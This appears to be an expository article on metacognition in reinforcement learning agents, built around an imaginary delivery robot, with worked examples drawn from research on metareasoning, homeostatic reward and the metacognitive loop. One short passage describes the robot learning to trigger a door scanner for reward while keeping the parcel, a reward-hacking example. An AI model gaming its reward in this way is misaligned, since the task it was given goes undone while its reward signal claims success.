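# Metacognition in reinforcement learning agents: how agents monitor and reprioritise their own goals

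## Reward, goals and metacognition in a learning agent

Metacognition is the monitoring and regulation of one's own thinking. A student who notices that they have not understood a chapter and rereads it is doing both. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves its behaviour by trial and error. Researchers in this field use "metacognition" for mechanisms that track something about the agent itself, such as its errors or success rate, and change what it does in response. An agent with several goals needs some way to select which one to pursue at a given time, and a metacognitive mechanism could do this using a record of how well the agent is doing at each goal.

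The study of metacognition in learning agents takes the terms reward, policy and value from reinforcement learning, and monitoring and control from the psychology of memory. A delivery robot in an office building can illustrate both sets of terms. It has parcels to deliver, a battery that runs down, and a worn wheel that will get worse until the robot visits the workshop. The robot and its numbers are imaginary.

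### States, rewards and prediction errors

A state describes the agent's situation. The robot's state includes its position, the parcels on board, its battery charge and the condition of its wheel. In each state the agent takes an action, such as driving to the next junction or docking at the charger. A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each action. After every action the agent enters a new state and receives a reward, a single number that its learning algorithm uses to improve its behaviour. For example, the robot might receive 10 for each parcel it hands over and 0 otherwise.

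*Rational metareasoning and the plasticity of cognitive control* (Lieder, Shenhav and colleagues, 2018) defines a Markov decision process by five components: the possible states, an initial state, the possible actions, the probabilities of moving between states under each action, and the reward function. Real agents rarely see the whole state. A robot may have no sensor for wheel wear, for example, and have to infer it from vibration. The usual remedy is to treat the agent's beliefs about the situation as the state, which turns the problem back into an ordinary Markov decision process. This matters for metacognition because an agent can have beliefs about itself as well as its surroundings.

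A reward of 10 at the door gives no guidance three corridors away. The value function fills the gap. It is the discounted sum of future reward that the agent can expect from a state if it follows a given policy:

V(s) = E[ r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + … ]

Here r₁ is the reward for the next step, r₂ is the reward for the step after that, and E stands for the average over everything that might happen. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. If γ is 0.9 and a robot will hand over its last parcel on the third step from now, the value of its current state is 0.9² × 10 = 8.1, and the value one step later is 9.

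The agent does not start out with these values. It estimates them, and it corrects each estimate by means of the prediction error, also called the temporal-difference error:

δ = r + γ·V(s′) − V(s)

In words, δ is the reward just received, plus the discounted value of the new state s′, minus the value the agent had predicted for the old state s. If the robot moves one step closer as expected, δ is 0 + 0.9 × 9 − 8.1 = 0, and the estimate stays the same. If it turns the corner and finds the corridor full of chairs, so that the new state is worth only 5, δ is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 8.1 = −3.6. The algorithm moves the old estimate a fraction of the way towards the evidence by adding α·δ, where α is the learning rate. With α at 0.1, the estimate for that corner drops from 8.1 to 7.74.

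The prediction error is the difference between what the agent predicted and what happened. Under a loose definition of metacognition, every agent that learns from this error already monitors itself, so the definition would include almost every agent in the field.

### Goals and priorities

With one reward function, the robot has one job, and its designer has to hope that it learns whatever else the job requires, such as keeping its battery charged so that it can deliver parcels. Goal-conditioned learning makes the separate jobs explicit. The agent receives a goal g as an extra input, and its policy, value function and reward all depend on g. The reward is commonly 1 when the new state satisfies the goal and 0 when it does not. The same action, docking at the charger, then earns a reward of 1 if the goal is a full battery and 0 if the goal is a parcel delivered to door 14.

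The arrangement lets a single network learn all the goals together and use the same experience for more than one of them. If an agent heads for door 14 and ends up at the workshop by mistake, the delivery fails, but the agent can still use the trip to learn how to reach the workshop.

Goal-conditioned learning does not specify where the goal g comes from. The algorithm improves behaviour for whichever goal it is given, whether a person, a timetable or the agent's own selection rule chose it. If self-monitoring affects the agent's priorities, it does so through that selection rule.

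Four terms are easy to run together here, and the robot keeps them apart:

- Reward is the number, the 10 that arrives with a successful delivery.
- A goal is a state or outcome that the robot's behaviour currently works towards, such as the parcel being at door 14.
- The priority goal is the one among its goals that governs its actions at the moment. With a parcel aboard and 12% charge left, the robot turns round and heads for the charger, so recharging has priority.
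- A top-level goal is one that the agent holds for its own sake. In this robot, delivering parcels is top-level. Recharging and repair are steps towards it.

An agent's reward and its goal can differ. Suppose the reward in fact arrives whenever the scanner at the door beeps, and the robot learns to trigger the scanner and drive off with the parcel still on board. The reward function is still as the designer wrote it, but the robot's behaviour is directed at producing a beep. A goal also doesn't need an explicit representation. A robot trained only on parcel rewards may go to the charger at 15% charge simply because well-charged states have higher value, even though nothing in its program represents "recharge".

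A goal's priority is also distinct from whether it is a top-level goal. A robot that interrupts a delivery to recharge has reordered its goals, but its top-level goal is still to deliver parcels. If its designer had added a separate reward for a full battery, the robot would also pursue charge for its own sake. The two designs would look the same on a busy day. With no parcels to deliver now or later, the first robot would have no reason to charge, while the second would keep topping up its battery.

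### Monitoring and control

The psychologist John Flavell coined the term "metacognition" in the 1970s. His 1979 model has four interacting parts: knowledge about cognition, experiences such as a feeling of difficulty, goals, and strategies for reaching them. Oh and Gobet (2025) rewrote the model as an algorithm in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*. The agent retrieves what it knows about the task, registers how hard the task seems, picks a strategy and carries it out. It then judges the result, updates its knowledge and repeats the cycle until it reaches the goal.

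Flavell's metacognitive knowledge concerns the agent, the task and the available strategies. For the robot, this could be its success rate on ramps, the fact that today's load is heavy, and the fact that the lift works better than the ramp for heavy loads. The nearest thing to an experience of difficulty would be a run of large prediction errors halfway up the ramp.

Oh and Gobet also point out that the model stores no information from one cycle to the next, so the loop as they write it ends only when the agent succeeds. This is a serious gap for an agent with several goals. With a memory, they suggest, the agent could also stop after repeated failures, after spending too much effort, or once another objective had become more pressing than its original one. Their paper translates theory into pseudocode and contains no experiments, so it offers no evidence that a machine built this way would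 do better.

Later researchers most readily applied to machines a simpler account of metacognition, which Nelson and Narens (1990) developed in their work on human memory. It divides cognitive processes into two or more interrelated levels. The basic case has an object level and a meta level, terms they took from the mathematician Hilbert. The object level carries out a task, such as searching memory for a name, while the meta level oversees it. Koriat (2007) describes the same division in everyday terms: people observe themselves as they learn, remember and weigh up options, and regulate their thoughts and actions accordingly.

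Monitoring carries information from the object level up to the meta level, such as how close a person is to recalling a name. Control carries decisions back down, such as whether to keep searching or give up. Oh and Gobet stress that the relation is asymmetric, because the meta level has a model of the object level but not the reverse.

In the robot, the object level consists of driving and learning values. A meta level would be a further process that monitors the prediction errors in each corridor and uses them to control the robot's behaviour, for example by lowering its speed in the east wing or scheduling practice runs when errors there stay large. Monitoring and control can also exist separately. The robot might log errors that no process reads, which is only monitoring, or have a timer that sends it to the charger every two hours, which is only control.

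Whether an agent's monitoring fits Nelson and Narens's scheme also depends on what information flows upward. A delivery robot's count of failed deliveries fits because it measures how well the robot's policy works. A battery gauge measures the robot's body, so it fits only under a looser reading of the scheme. Many agents described as self-monitoring track something like battery level but not how well their policy works.

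Machine learning researchers have not kept to this scheme. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) reviewed the work on large language models in *Metacognition in LLMs* and found no agreed definition. Many papers use the word to mean simply reflecting on an output and then revising it. One definition they collected is a model's internal belief that it knows a claim, whether or not the claim is true. Another is the capacity to maintain performance by changing strategy when the task changes, and it requires observable signs of the change as evidence. A system could easily satisfy one of these and fail the other. Liu and colleagues include all the definitions, which is reasonable in a survey but does not help anyone decide whether a particular agent has metacognition.

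*Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), offers a more usable way to filter findings on metacognition. They note that the term covers everything from calibrated confidence scores to written reflections, and they ask of each finding what the system monitors, how we know, and whether it uses the result to control what it does next. The last question rules out many findings. On their reading of the literature on language models, evidence of control is even more limited than evidence of monitoring.

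Confidence scores, the most common form of monitoring in this literature, can be calibrated without being sensitive. An agent's confidence is calibrated if it matches the agent's overall success rate, and sensitive if it is higher when the agent is right than when it is wrong. A robot that reports 80% confidence before every delivery and succeeds in 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which delivery to attempt first because it is the same for all of them.

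### Deciding how much to think

Rational metareasoning, a line of work in artificial intelligence that goes back to the late 1980s, offers an exact theory of how long an agent should plan before acting, which it treats as a decision problem in its own right. For example, a robot can compare routes before it sets off, but each comparison takes time and charge that it could have spent driving. Oh and Gobet distinguish metareasoning, which allocates effort within a task, from meta-learning, which improves how an agent learns across many tasks.

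The construction reuses the Markov decision process and changes what goes into it. The states are now states of information, in the robot's case its current estimates of how good each route is. The actions are computations, such as simulating the route through the loading bay, together with one special action that ends the planning and starts the drive. Lieder and colleagues write the reward at this meta level as

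r(s, c) = u(X) − cost(s, c)

where c is the computation, X is the outcome of the action that the agent ends up taking, and u is the utility of that outcome. Thinking never earns anything directly. It costs something, and it pays only through better action.

*Reflection and action under scarce resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) defines the expected value of computation as the net change in value that an agent can expect from using a computational resource. Oh and Gobet express this as the expected improvement in the decision minus the value lost by deliberating.

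Suppose the best route the robot has found so far is worth 10. One more planning step carries a penalty of 1 and has a 30% chance of revealing a route worth 16. If the step finds nothing, the robot still has its old route, so the expected value of its best route after planning is 0.3 × 16 + 0.7 × 10 = 11.8. This is an average improvement of 1.8, or 0.8 after the penalty, so the step is worth taking. At a 10% chance, the improvement is only 0.6 and the net value is −0.4, so the robot should stop planning and drive. The break-even point is a chance of one in six.

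If the new route could be worth at most 9, the step would be worthless however likely it was to find that route, because the robot would take the old one anyway. Chen, Callaway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits* that further thinking about an option is most likely to change the decision when the option's estimated value is still very uncertain or is close to that of its nearest competitor. There is no reason to think further about an option that is clearly the worst.

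The one-step sum can mislead, though. Let the robot spend 1 on loading a floor plan, which reveals no route by itself but makes possible a further step, also costing 1, with an even chance of finding the route worth 16. Judged alone, loading the plan is worth −1. The two steps together are worth 0.5 × 6 − 2 = 1. For this reason Lieder and colleagues define the expected value of a computation so that it includes everything the agent can gain by continuing optimally afterwards:

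EVOC(c, s) = E[ r(s, c) + V*(s′) ]

V* is the value function of the best possible thinking strategy, and s′ is the information state after the computation. The formula has the same form as the one for ordinary action values in reinforcement learning.

To compute the optimal value function, V*, the agent must consider every sequence of thoughts it might have, which is harder than the problem it wanted to save effort on. Chen and colleagues report that a founder of rational metareasoning eventually abandoned the search for optimal strategies because of this difficulty. In most recent work, the agent learns the values from experience instead of deriving them on the spot. Lieder and colleagues built a model that predicts the value of exerting mental control from features of the situation, and tested it against five published experiments on people. One concerned visual attention, and the other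 four used interference tasks such as the Stroop task, in which a participant sees the word "red" printed in green and has to name the colour of the ink. The model fitted the results better than simple association or a rule of repeating whatever had just worked.

Machines can learn the same trade-off. Chen and colleagues trained a recurrent neural network that could take "mental" actions, which return relevant information and slightly reduce the reward but leave the environment unchanged. In a task modelled on people choosing between snacks, the network learned to sample the options it was uncertain about and, when there were three, to stop sampling the worst one early. People's eye movements show a similar pattern. The same policy selected both mental and external actions, so the network did not need a separate module to regulate its thinking. Oh and Gobet describe how De Sabbata and colleagues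 (2024) applied the approach to language models, rewarding chains of reasoning according to how much they raised the probability of the correct answer, with a penalty for length. The trained models wrote shorter chains for easier problems.

### How people learn how much to plan

*Have I done enough planning or should I plan more?* (He, Jain and Lieder, 2022) describes an experiment designed to test whether people learn this by reinforcement. Participants guided a spider through a maze on a screen. Every location in the maze hid a gain or a loss, and participants could click on a location to reveal its value before choosing a path. Each click lowered their score, and the researchers could measure planning by counting the clicks.

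The hidden values ranged from −1000 to 100 in some mazes, where a careless path could lose a lot of points, and from −6 to 6 in others. Each click deducted either 5 points or 1. The researchers recruited 208 people, assigned each to one of the four combinations of value range and click deduction for 35 rounds, and excluded 15 who never clicked.

Over the rounds, the 193 remaining participants clicked more when the stakes were high and less when they were low. At high stakes they averaged about 5.6 clicks per round, whether the fee per click was 1 point or 5. At low stakes they averaged 2.6 clicks with the 1-point fee and 0.6 with the 5-point fee. The value of computation predicts this pattern, because the difference between the two fees hardly matters when a bad path can lose 1000 points. Clicks are only a proxy for thinking. They measure how much information people uncovered, and silent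 thinking may have followed a different pattern.

He and colleagues compared eight models of how participants learned to plan. Half of the models learned the value of each planning operation, and half used REINFORCE, which directly adjusts the planning policy towards choices that led to higher reward. Some versions added a metacognitive pseudo-reward, which the learner generates for itself after each planning step. It equals the expected return of the path that now looks best minus that of the path that looked best before the step, with both judged using the new information.

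Suppose the delivery robot rates two routes at 10 and 8, and a planning step reveals that the first is blocked and worth only 2. The value of its best route has fallen from 10 to 8, but the pseudo-reward is 8 − 2 = 6, because without the step the robot would have taken the blocked route. A step that reveals bad news therefore gets a positive pseudo-reward if it leads the robot to a better plan in time, while a step that leaves the plan unchanged gets zero. In the earlier example, the signal would be 6 in the 30% of cases where the step finds a better route and 0 otherwise. Its average is 1.8, which is the expected improvement, not counting the resources used for planning. A learner with this signal gets feedback after each planning step instead of having to wait for the outcome of the journey.

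The evidence that people generate a pseudo-reward is suggestive at best. The evidence for direct policy adjustment is fairly good, because REINFORCE models best explained 137 of the 193 participants. Across all the models, however, versions with and without the pseudo-reward explained people about equally well. The best single model did include it, but the authors estimate that this model describes only a quarter of the population. They put the probability that it describes more people than any other model at 88%, although they write of 95% confidence in the text. They also tested versions with a separate first stage that decides only whether to continue planning, but most participants' behaviour did not support such a stage.

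In all of this work the goal stays fixed and the agent regulates only its thinking. The Stroop participants had instructions to name the ink, and the people guiding the spider sought a high score throughout. The meta-level actions here are planning steps and a decision to stop, although the mathematics would also allow goals to take the place of computations. A robot using this approach could work out whether to compare one more route to door 14, but not whether it should be going there at all with 12% charge and a worn wheel.

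## Priorities set by competing needs

The simplest way to decide whether the robot should carry on to door 14 is to let its needs compete, so that the most pressing one governs its behaviour. Herbert Simon worked out what such a system requires in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967). He was replying to the psychologist Ulric Neisser, who had complained that computer models of thinking pursued only one motive, while human activity nearly always serves several at once. Simon argued that a processor that does one thing at a time can still serve many needs if it has one mechanism that ends goals and another that interrupts them.

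### How goals end and what interrupts them

Simon took the mind to be a serial processor, one that can attend to only a few things at once. He based this partly on the narrow span of human attention. He also argued that parallel processes need a coordinator if they depend on each other, and that the coordinator has to work serially. A serial processor of this kind runs a hierarchy of programs. In his example, a program for walking to the 1400 block calls a program for walking one block, which consists of single steps. Every step serves the program at the top, so a second need gets no attention until that program ends.

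Simon listed four conditions that can end a program. The robot might end its delivery because the parcel has reached door 14, or because the parcel has reached the reception desk on the right floor and that is good enough. It might also stop because ten minutes have passed, which Simon called impatience, or because it has tried both the lift and the ramp without success, which he called discouragement. Oh and Gobet found that Flavell's model lacked the last two conditions.

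If every goal ends sooner or later, an agent can pursue one while the others wait in a queue. According to Simon, this works only if meeting all the needs takes a small part of the available time and the agent detects each need well before it becomes critical. Suppose a robot uses at most 8% of its battery on a delivery and at most 5% to reach the charger. The need to recharge may arise just after a delivery has begun, so a robot with a queue has to detect it at 13% charge or higher. If it detects the need at 13% and chairs in the corridor then raise the delivery's battery use to 10%, the robot can run flat on the way to the charger.

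A robot that can interrupt itself could register the need to charge when its battery reaches 5% and break off the delivery. This requires a process that checks for urgent conditions almost continuously and can suspend the main program when it finds one. The robot may then resume the delivery or drop it. For bodily needs, Simon proposed that each drive grows with the time since the organism last met the need, and interrupts other activity once it crosses a threshold. The drive grows faster for needs with smaller reserves. The robot's battery lasts hours and its wheel lasts months, so charging would interrupt deliveries far more often than repairs would.

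Simon equated much of what people call emotion with this interrupt system. A loud noise, an empty stomach or an anxious memory can trigger it. Practice makes interruptions rarer. A novice cyclist keeps breaking off a conversation to attend to the road, while a skilled one can do both. An intense stimulus that persists can do harm because it keeps interrupting the response that would deal with it. *Emotions and desires as interrupts*, a book chapter that builds on Simon's theory, adds that an interrupt may break off a plan with distant benefits, so an agent needs some commitment to its plans, but not blind commitment.

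Simon argued from existing psychological findings and did not simulate the whole system. His closest example was EPAM, a model of rote learning that could interrupt its work when a new syllable appeared. His thresholds let the robot detect that a need is urgent, but they don't determine which need comes first if the battery and the wheel both cross their thresholds.

### Reward as the reduction of a need

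Homeostatic reinforcement learning puts all the needs on one scale. In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, Keramati and Gutkin (2014) combined models of homeostasis with reinforcement learning. Homeostasis is the process that keeps quantities such as body temperature within narrow bounds. Models of it explain why a hungry animal eats but not how it learns a complicated route to food. Reinforcement learning explains how the animal learns the route but assumes the reward is already defined.

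In their theory, each internal variable hᵢ has a set point hᵢ*, its ideal level. Drive is a measure of how far the variables are from their set points:

D = ( Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ )^(1/m)

The exponents n and m determine how strongly large deficits count. The reward for an outcome is the reduction in drive that it brings about:

r = D(before) − D(after)

Let n be 2 and m be 1, so that drive is the sum of the squared deficits. The robot's charge is 4 units below its set point and its deliveries are 2 below theirs, which makes the drive 4² + 2² = 20. One unit of charge would bring it down to 3² + 2² = 13, for a reward of 7. One delivery would bring it down to 4² + 1² = 17, for a reward of 3. If the robot starts by charging, the rewards change as follows:

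| Charge deficit | Delivery deficit | Drive | Reward for one unit of charge | Reward for one delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 20 | 7 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 13 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 3 |

After two units of charge, the needs are equal and recharging no longer has priority. After a third unit, delivering has priority. The robot picks actions by their expected reward, and the rewards have changed because its condition has changed. No component of the robot represents its goals or decides to reorder them. Whether this is metacognition is debatable, since the robot measures only its battery and its backlog.

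Squaring the deficits makes each unit of charge earn more when the battery is lower. If n and m were both 1, every unit of charge and every delivery would earn 1 until its deficit was gone, so charging a nearly flat battery would earn no more per unit than charging a nearly full one. The rewards also depend on the units. If the designer recorded charge in half-units, the same shortage would count as 8, and the amount of charge that had earned 7 would earn 8² − 6² = 28. The designer's choice of exponents and units therefore strongly affects the robot's priorities.

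With m at 1, the reward for a delivery doesn't depend on the battery. Keramati and Gutkin wanted one need to weaken the appeal of meeting another, because hunger suppresses sexual behaviour in animals and a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus. They get this effect when n > m > 1, so a severe need takes priority partly because it lowers the reward for meeting other needs. With n at 4 and m at 2, the robot's first delivery earns 3 if the battery is full but only about 0.46 if charge is 4 units short.

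Under this theory, excess also earns a negative reward, because charging the battery beyond its set point moves it away from that point. Earlier models, which multiplied the size of an outcome by the level of deprivation, have no point at which the reward becomes negative.

An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm uses these rewards, so distance and delay also affect what the robot does first. With the discount factor of 0.9 used earlier, a reward of 7 at the charger is worth less than the reward of 3 at door 14 if the charger is nine steps farther away. The robot might then sensibly deliver first, even though it needs charge more.

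Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent that maximises this reward also keeps its total discounted drive as low as possible, provided that it discounts the future. Their proof uses continuous time. In discrete steps, with D₀ for the drive at the start and D₁, D₂ and so on for the drive after each step, the discounted rewards add up to

D₀ − (1 − γ)·(D₁ + γ·D₂ + γ²·D₃ + …)

The agent cannot change D₀, so it can raise the total only by keeping later drive low. Without discounting, the rises and falls in drive cancel, and the total depends only on where the agent starts and ends. Suppose the battery is the robot's only need and is 4 units short. Charging fully at once gives a reward of 16. If the robot first lets the shortage grow to 10 units, it gets a reward of −84, then 100 when it charges fully. The undiscounted total is 16 both times. With γ at 0.9, the detour gives only −84 + 0.9 × 100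 = 6, so charging at once is better.

An agent of this kind can learn to act before a need arises. In an earlier experiment, animals received a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, after a cue. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. When the cue came without the injection on the ninth day, their temperature rose above normal, so they had evidently learned to warm up in advance. Keramati and Gutkin simulated this experiment with agents that could either warm themselves or do nothing, and the agents learned to warm themselves in response to the cue. The robot could likewise learn to charge before a long afternoon round while its battery was still fairly full.

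A second simulation addressed the danger of learning by trial and error when some errors are fatal. An agent started 30 units from its set point, with no knowledge of which actions helped, and could move one unit up or down at each step. Over a million steps it never strayed more than 40 units from the set point. Keramati and Gutkin present this as a possible explanation of how animals avoid lethal states without experiencing them. But when they ran 100,000 agents for 1,500 steps each, the largest deviation was 61. If a deviation of 50 had been lethal, at least one agent would have died, so the mechanism makes extreme states rare but does not rule them out.

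The agent also has to estimate how much an outcome will reduce its drive, and the estimate can be wrong. Thirsty animals learned to peck a key for water by mouth, but not for the same amount delivered straight to the stomach. The theory explains this by assuming that animals judge the benefit of water by its taste and feel. By the same reasoning, saccharin is attractive because its taste leads animals to expect calories that it doesn't provide. A robot that estimated incoming charge from the click of the docking contacts could make the same mistake and stay docked at a charger that supplies no power.

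The simulations reproduce the patterns in the animal data using exponents and set points that the modellers chose. This shows that the theory can account for the behaviour, but not that brains compute drive in this way. Keramati and Gutkin list predictions that could count against the theory if they fail. For example, if each lever press suddenly delivers less food, the animal should respond with a short burst of extra presses before it settles at a new rate. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (2024) later extended the approach with deep neural networks.

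Some needs are not bodily, such as the robot's need to clear its backlog of parcels. Juechems and Summerfield (2019), in *Where does value come from?*, extend set points to goals such as financial stability, professional status and moral worth. They start from what they call the reward paradox. Reinforcement learning assumes that the environment supplies rewards, but in nature there are only sensations, such as the taste of an apple or the warmth of an embrace, and the animal has to work out their value. If reward is progress towards a set point, it needs no outside source. They suggest that people learn new set points and try to keep all of them in balance, giving the most weight to the most neglected one.

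This is an opinion article, and its claim about status and moral worth is harder to test than its claim about thirst, because researchers can measure hydration directly. A designer who uses set points also still has to decide how many deliveries are enough.

### Pain as the price of a bid

In homeostatic reinforcement learning, the agent scores an action by its effect on measured quantities. An agent may instead contain several rival policies, each suited to different circumstances. It must then judge how far to trust each policy's indication that it fits the current situation. Kolodny, Moyal and Edelman (2021) propose in *A possible evolutionary function of phenomenal conscious experience of pain* that pain solves this problem.

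*Emotions and desires as interrupts* treats pain as the most basic interrupt, an alarm broadcast to the whole system. Kolodny and colleagues object that an alarm need not hurt. A reflex already pulls the hand away from a flame, and a negative reward can train an agent to avoid flames in future. A self-driving car could value safety in this way without feeling anything. They reason that if pain has a function of its own, it must be something other than carrying information about damage.

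They find a candidate in the biological theory of honest signalling. A peacock's tail is a handicap that only a healthy bird can bear, which makes it hard to fake and so a reliable sign of quality to a peahen. Kolodny and colleagues apply this idea inside a single animal, using the actor-critic design from reinforcement learning, in which an actor chooses actions and a critic evaluates the results. Their version has many actors that bid for control of behaviour, each promoting one plan for a particular kind of situation.

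An actor gains if it wins control and its plan works, and it may be penalised if the plan fails. The system needs to select actors whose confidence is justified, but if bidding were free, an overconfident actor could bid every time. Every actor therefore pays the same cost up front from an account that reflects its confidence, and good outcomes replenish the account. Kolodny and colleagues identify paying this cost with pain. When someone reaches through brambles for blackberries, the cost is the scratches, and the outcome affects how readily they will push through thorns next time.

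An invented example shows how the filter could work. Suppose each bid costs 2 and a successful plan earns back 3. The robot's lift policy succeeds nine times in ten, so it gains an average of 0.7 per attempt. Its ramp policy succeeds half the time and loses an average of 0.5, so an account of 10 would last about twenty attempts. A policy breaks even if it succeeds two times in three. If each bid cost 2.5, it would have to succeed five times in six.

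One difficulty with this example is that each account's balance records how well the policy has done, so the system could presumably rank the policies by balance without charging them anything. Kolodny and colleagues consider a similar objection, that the critic could suppress whichever actor caused the trouble. They concede that pain need not work better than this, and that evolution may have arrived at it by accident and then become stuck with it. They also suggest that pain makes behaviour more flexible, because an animal can accept pain now for a larger benefit later. *The value of consciousness* (2025) gives feeling a simpler role, as a proxy signal for how good or bad a state is for the organism, in an account that uses no bids.

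Kolodny and colleagues' proposal is a hypothesis about animals, and they did not simulate it. They predict that adding pain-like costs to an artificial actor-critic system would make it outperform standard reinforcement learning, but they leave that test to future work. They also expect brain circuits linking the cortex and the basal ganglia to carry a record of each actor's bidding strength, separate from the signals for reward. In the proposal, this record tracks how reliable the agent's own policies are, so it is closer to Nelson and Narens's idea of monitoring than a battery gauge is.

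### A robot that plans over its motivations

Competing needs and bidding actors can both reorder an agent's priorities without any component that considers the needs together. Chatila, Renaudo and colleagues (2018) wanted a robot that does consider them together. In *Toward Self-Aware Robots*, they complain that robotics has usually treated motivations as simple drives, such as a falling energy level, with one drive inhibiting another in response to outside stimuli. In their view, such a robot doesn't evaluate its motivations or choose among them.

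They represent each motivation as a finite state machine, a set of possible states with rules for moving between them. "Maintain a high battery level" is a permanent motivation, while "activate device A and then device B" is a chain of steps. Events in the world move a motivation from one state to another, and each transition can carry a positive or negative reward.

The first of three modules, the intentional module, tracks the current state of every motivation and the rewards now available. The operational module computes a policy for reaching each reward and predicts where that policy will lead. The deliberation module predicts how each policy would affect all the other motivations, and arranges the policies into the sequence with the highest total reward over a fixed period. It passes this sequence to a supervisory system, which carries it out.

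Looking ahead in this way can give priority to the task with the lowest immediate reward. Suppose the delivery robot has a full battery and time for four tasks. A delivery earns 10, a recharge earns 1, and a workshop visit has a reward of -2. With the worn wheel, each delivery drains the battery, so without a repair the robot can earn at most 22, by alternating deliveries and recharges. With a sound wheel, one charge is enough for three deliveries, so going to the workshop first and then delivering three times earns 28. If there were time for only three tasks, delivering first would earn 21 and repairing first would earn 18. The length of the planning period can therefore determine which goal gets priority.

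A homeostatic learner could also discover that repair increases its total reward, because its value function includes later rewards, but it could learn this only from experience. That knowledge would be spread across its value estimates, whereas the architecture of Chatila and colleagues keeps the motivations as separate items that the robot can reason about. In principle, a designer could add a motivation or change the reward for an existing one, and the robot could work out a new order of priority from the policies it already has.

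Chatila and colleagues call this meta-reasoning and consider it a core feature of self-awareness. The designer supplies the robot's motivations, and the robot decides how and in what order to satisfy them. Their claim that the robot determines its own goals is therefore true only of the goals it adopts as means. In the terms used earlier, the robot can change its priority goal but not its top-level goals. The paper says a robot should eventually learn new motivations but does not develop the idea.

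Their description of the decision system reports no experiment. The team had tested other combinations of modules. In one, a robot learned what it could do with objects by handling them. In another, which included the motivation module, robots and people collaborated on tasks such as clearing books off a table. The team had not validated the complete architecture, and some of the interfaces between modules did not yet exist. The paper therefore shows how a robot could deliberate about competing motivations, but gives no evidence that such a robot performs better than one whose drives simply compete.

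## A learner that detects its own failures

An agent that weighs its needs against one another can still fail if its policy stops working. Suppose someone moves the delivery robot's charger overnight. When its battery runs low, the robot correctly prioritises charging, but it drives to where the charger used to be. Its battery gauge doesn't show that the policy is at fault. In *The metacognitive loop I*, Anderson, Oates and colleagues (2006) proposed that agents should monitor their own performance for such failures, and tested the idea on a simple learner in a simulated world.

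### The metacognitive loop

Anderson and colleagues use the word "perturbation" for any change, in the world or in the agent, that affects how well the agent performs. The moved charger and the worn wheel are both perturbations. Their metacognitive loop has three steps: note, assess and guide. The agent holds expectations about its own performance and notes when results depart from them. It then assesses how serious the problem is and what it could do about it. Finally, it guides one of the possible responses into action.

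The robot might expect a delivery to door 14 to take six minutes. If three deliveries in a row take twenty, it notes a problem. It then assesses whether the delay is minor or a sign that its knowledge of the building is out of date. In the first case it might try a few other corridors, and in the second it might discard the routes it has learned and start again. An ordinary learner uses each prediction error only to correct an estimate, whereas the loop uses a run of them to change how the agent learns.

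Anderson and colleagues argue that an agent should monitor its own performance because it cannot monitor everything else. Nobody can say in advance which changes in the world will matter, but the agent has only a few measures of performance to track. They describe a robot in a race that drove into a fence its sensors could not detect. It kept pushing forward until its operators shut it down to save the motors. If the robot had expected to make forward progress, it would have detected the problem without a better sensor. They concede that a self-monitoring agent can miss a change for the better. If someone installs a faster lift in a wing that the robot avoids, the robot's performance stays the same, so it does not notice the improvement.

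The loop can also do harm, because an agent that reacts to a false alarm may damage a policy that was working. Leaving aside the cost of running the loop, it pays if

D × V > F × I

where D is the number of real changes the agent detects, V is the average benefit of responding to one, F is the number of false alarms and I is the average cost of each. A robot that detects two real changes a month and saves 40 deliveries each time gains 80 deliveries. If a false alarm costs it 5 deliveries, the loop stops paying at 16 false alarms a month.

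### Repairing a policy after the rewards change

The learner in the 2006 experiments used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates a value Q(s, a) for every action a in every state s. It corrects the estimate after each step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α·[ r + γ·max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a) ]

The term in brackets is the prediction error, in which the value of the new state is that of the best available next action, b. The learning rate α was 0.5 and the discount factor γ was 0.9. The learner took a random action 5% of the time and otherwise took the action with the highest estimated value.

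The learner's world was an 8-by-8 grid with rewards in two opposite corners. Whenever the learner reached a reward, the program moved the learner to a random square. After 10,000 steps with one pair of rewards, such as 10 and −10, the experimenters abruptly switched to another pair and let the learner continue for about 10,000 more. They tried 22 changes and ran each 20 times. They scored performance as the learner's average reward per step divided by the best average possible in that world.

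Q-learning never stops learning, so an unaided learner adapts eventually. But it performed worse after larger changes, with a correlation of −0.85 between its performance and the researchers' measure of the change. The hardest case was a full reversal, where the good corner became bad and the bad one good. With α at 0.5, a single visit lowers the value of stepping into the formerly good corner from 10 to 0, so the learner soon stops entering it. It still avoids the other corner, as it learned to do before the reversal. Even from a neighbouring square, it enters that corner only through a random move in the right direction, which has a 1.25% chance (0.05 × ¼).

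The simplest repair was to discard the policy after three unexpected rewards in a row and learn again from nothing. This helped most after large changes and did some harm after small ones. For example, when rewards of 19 and 21 swapped places, the learner discarded a policy that was still almost right. The learner could also be slow to react, because if it avoids a corner after two bad visits, it may wait a long time for a third unexpected reward.

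Anderson and colleagues therefore built a more sensitive version, which also counted a violation when a reward took three times as long as expected or when average reward fell to 85% of its expected level. It reacted faster but overreacted to minor problems, and some learners went through three or four policies in a single run. A gentler repair kept the policy and raised the share of random actions to 80%. The share either stayed there for 2,000 steps or returned gradually to 5% over the same period.

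The last version scored each violation for seriousness before choosing a repair. If the scores of three violations added up to more than 7, it discarded the policy. Otherwise, it temporarily explored more, in proportion to the total. It then waited 2,000 steps before responding again, to give the repair time to work.

| Learner | Response after three violations | Performance over all steps after the change | Performance over the last 2,000 steps |
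|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 0.530 | 0.60 |
| Simple loop | Discard the policy | 0.545 | – |
| Sensitive loop | Discard the policy | 0.546 | 0.64 |
| Steady exploration | 80% random actions for 2,000 steps | 0.510 | 0.70 |
| Decaying exploration | 80% random actions, falling to 5% | 0.526 | 0.66 |
| Sophisticated loop | Discard or explore, depending on the score | 0.567 | – |

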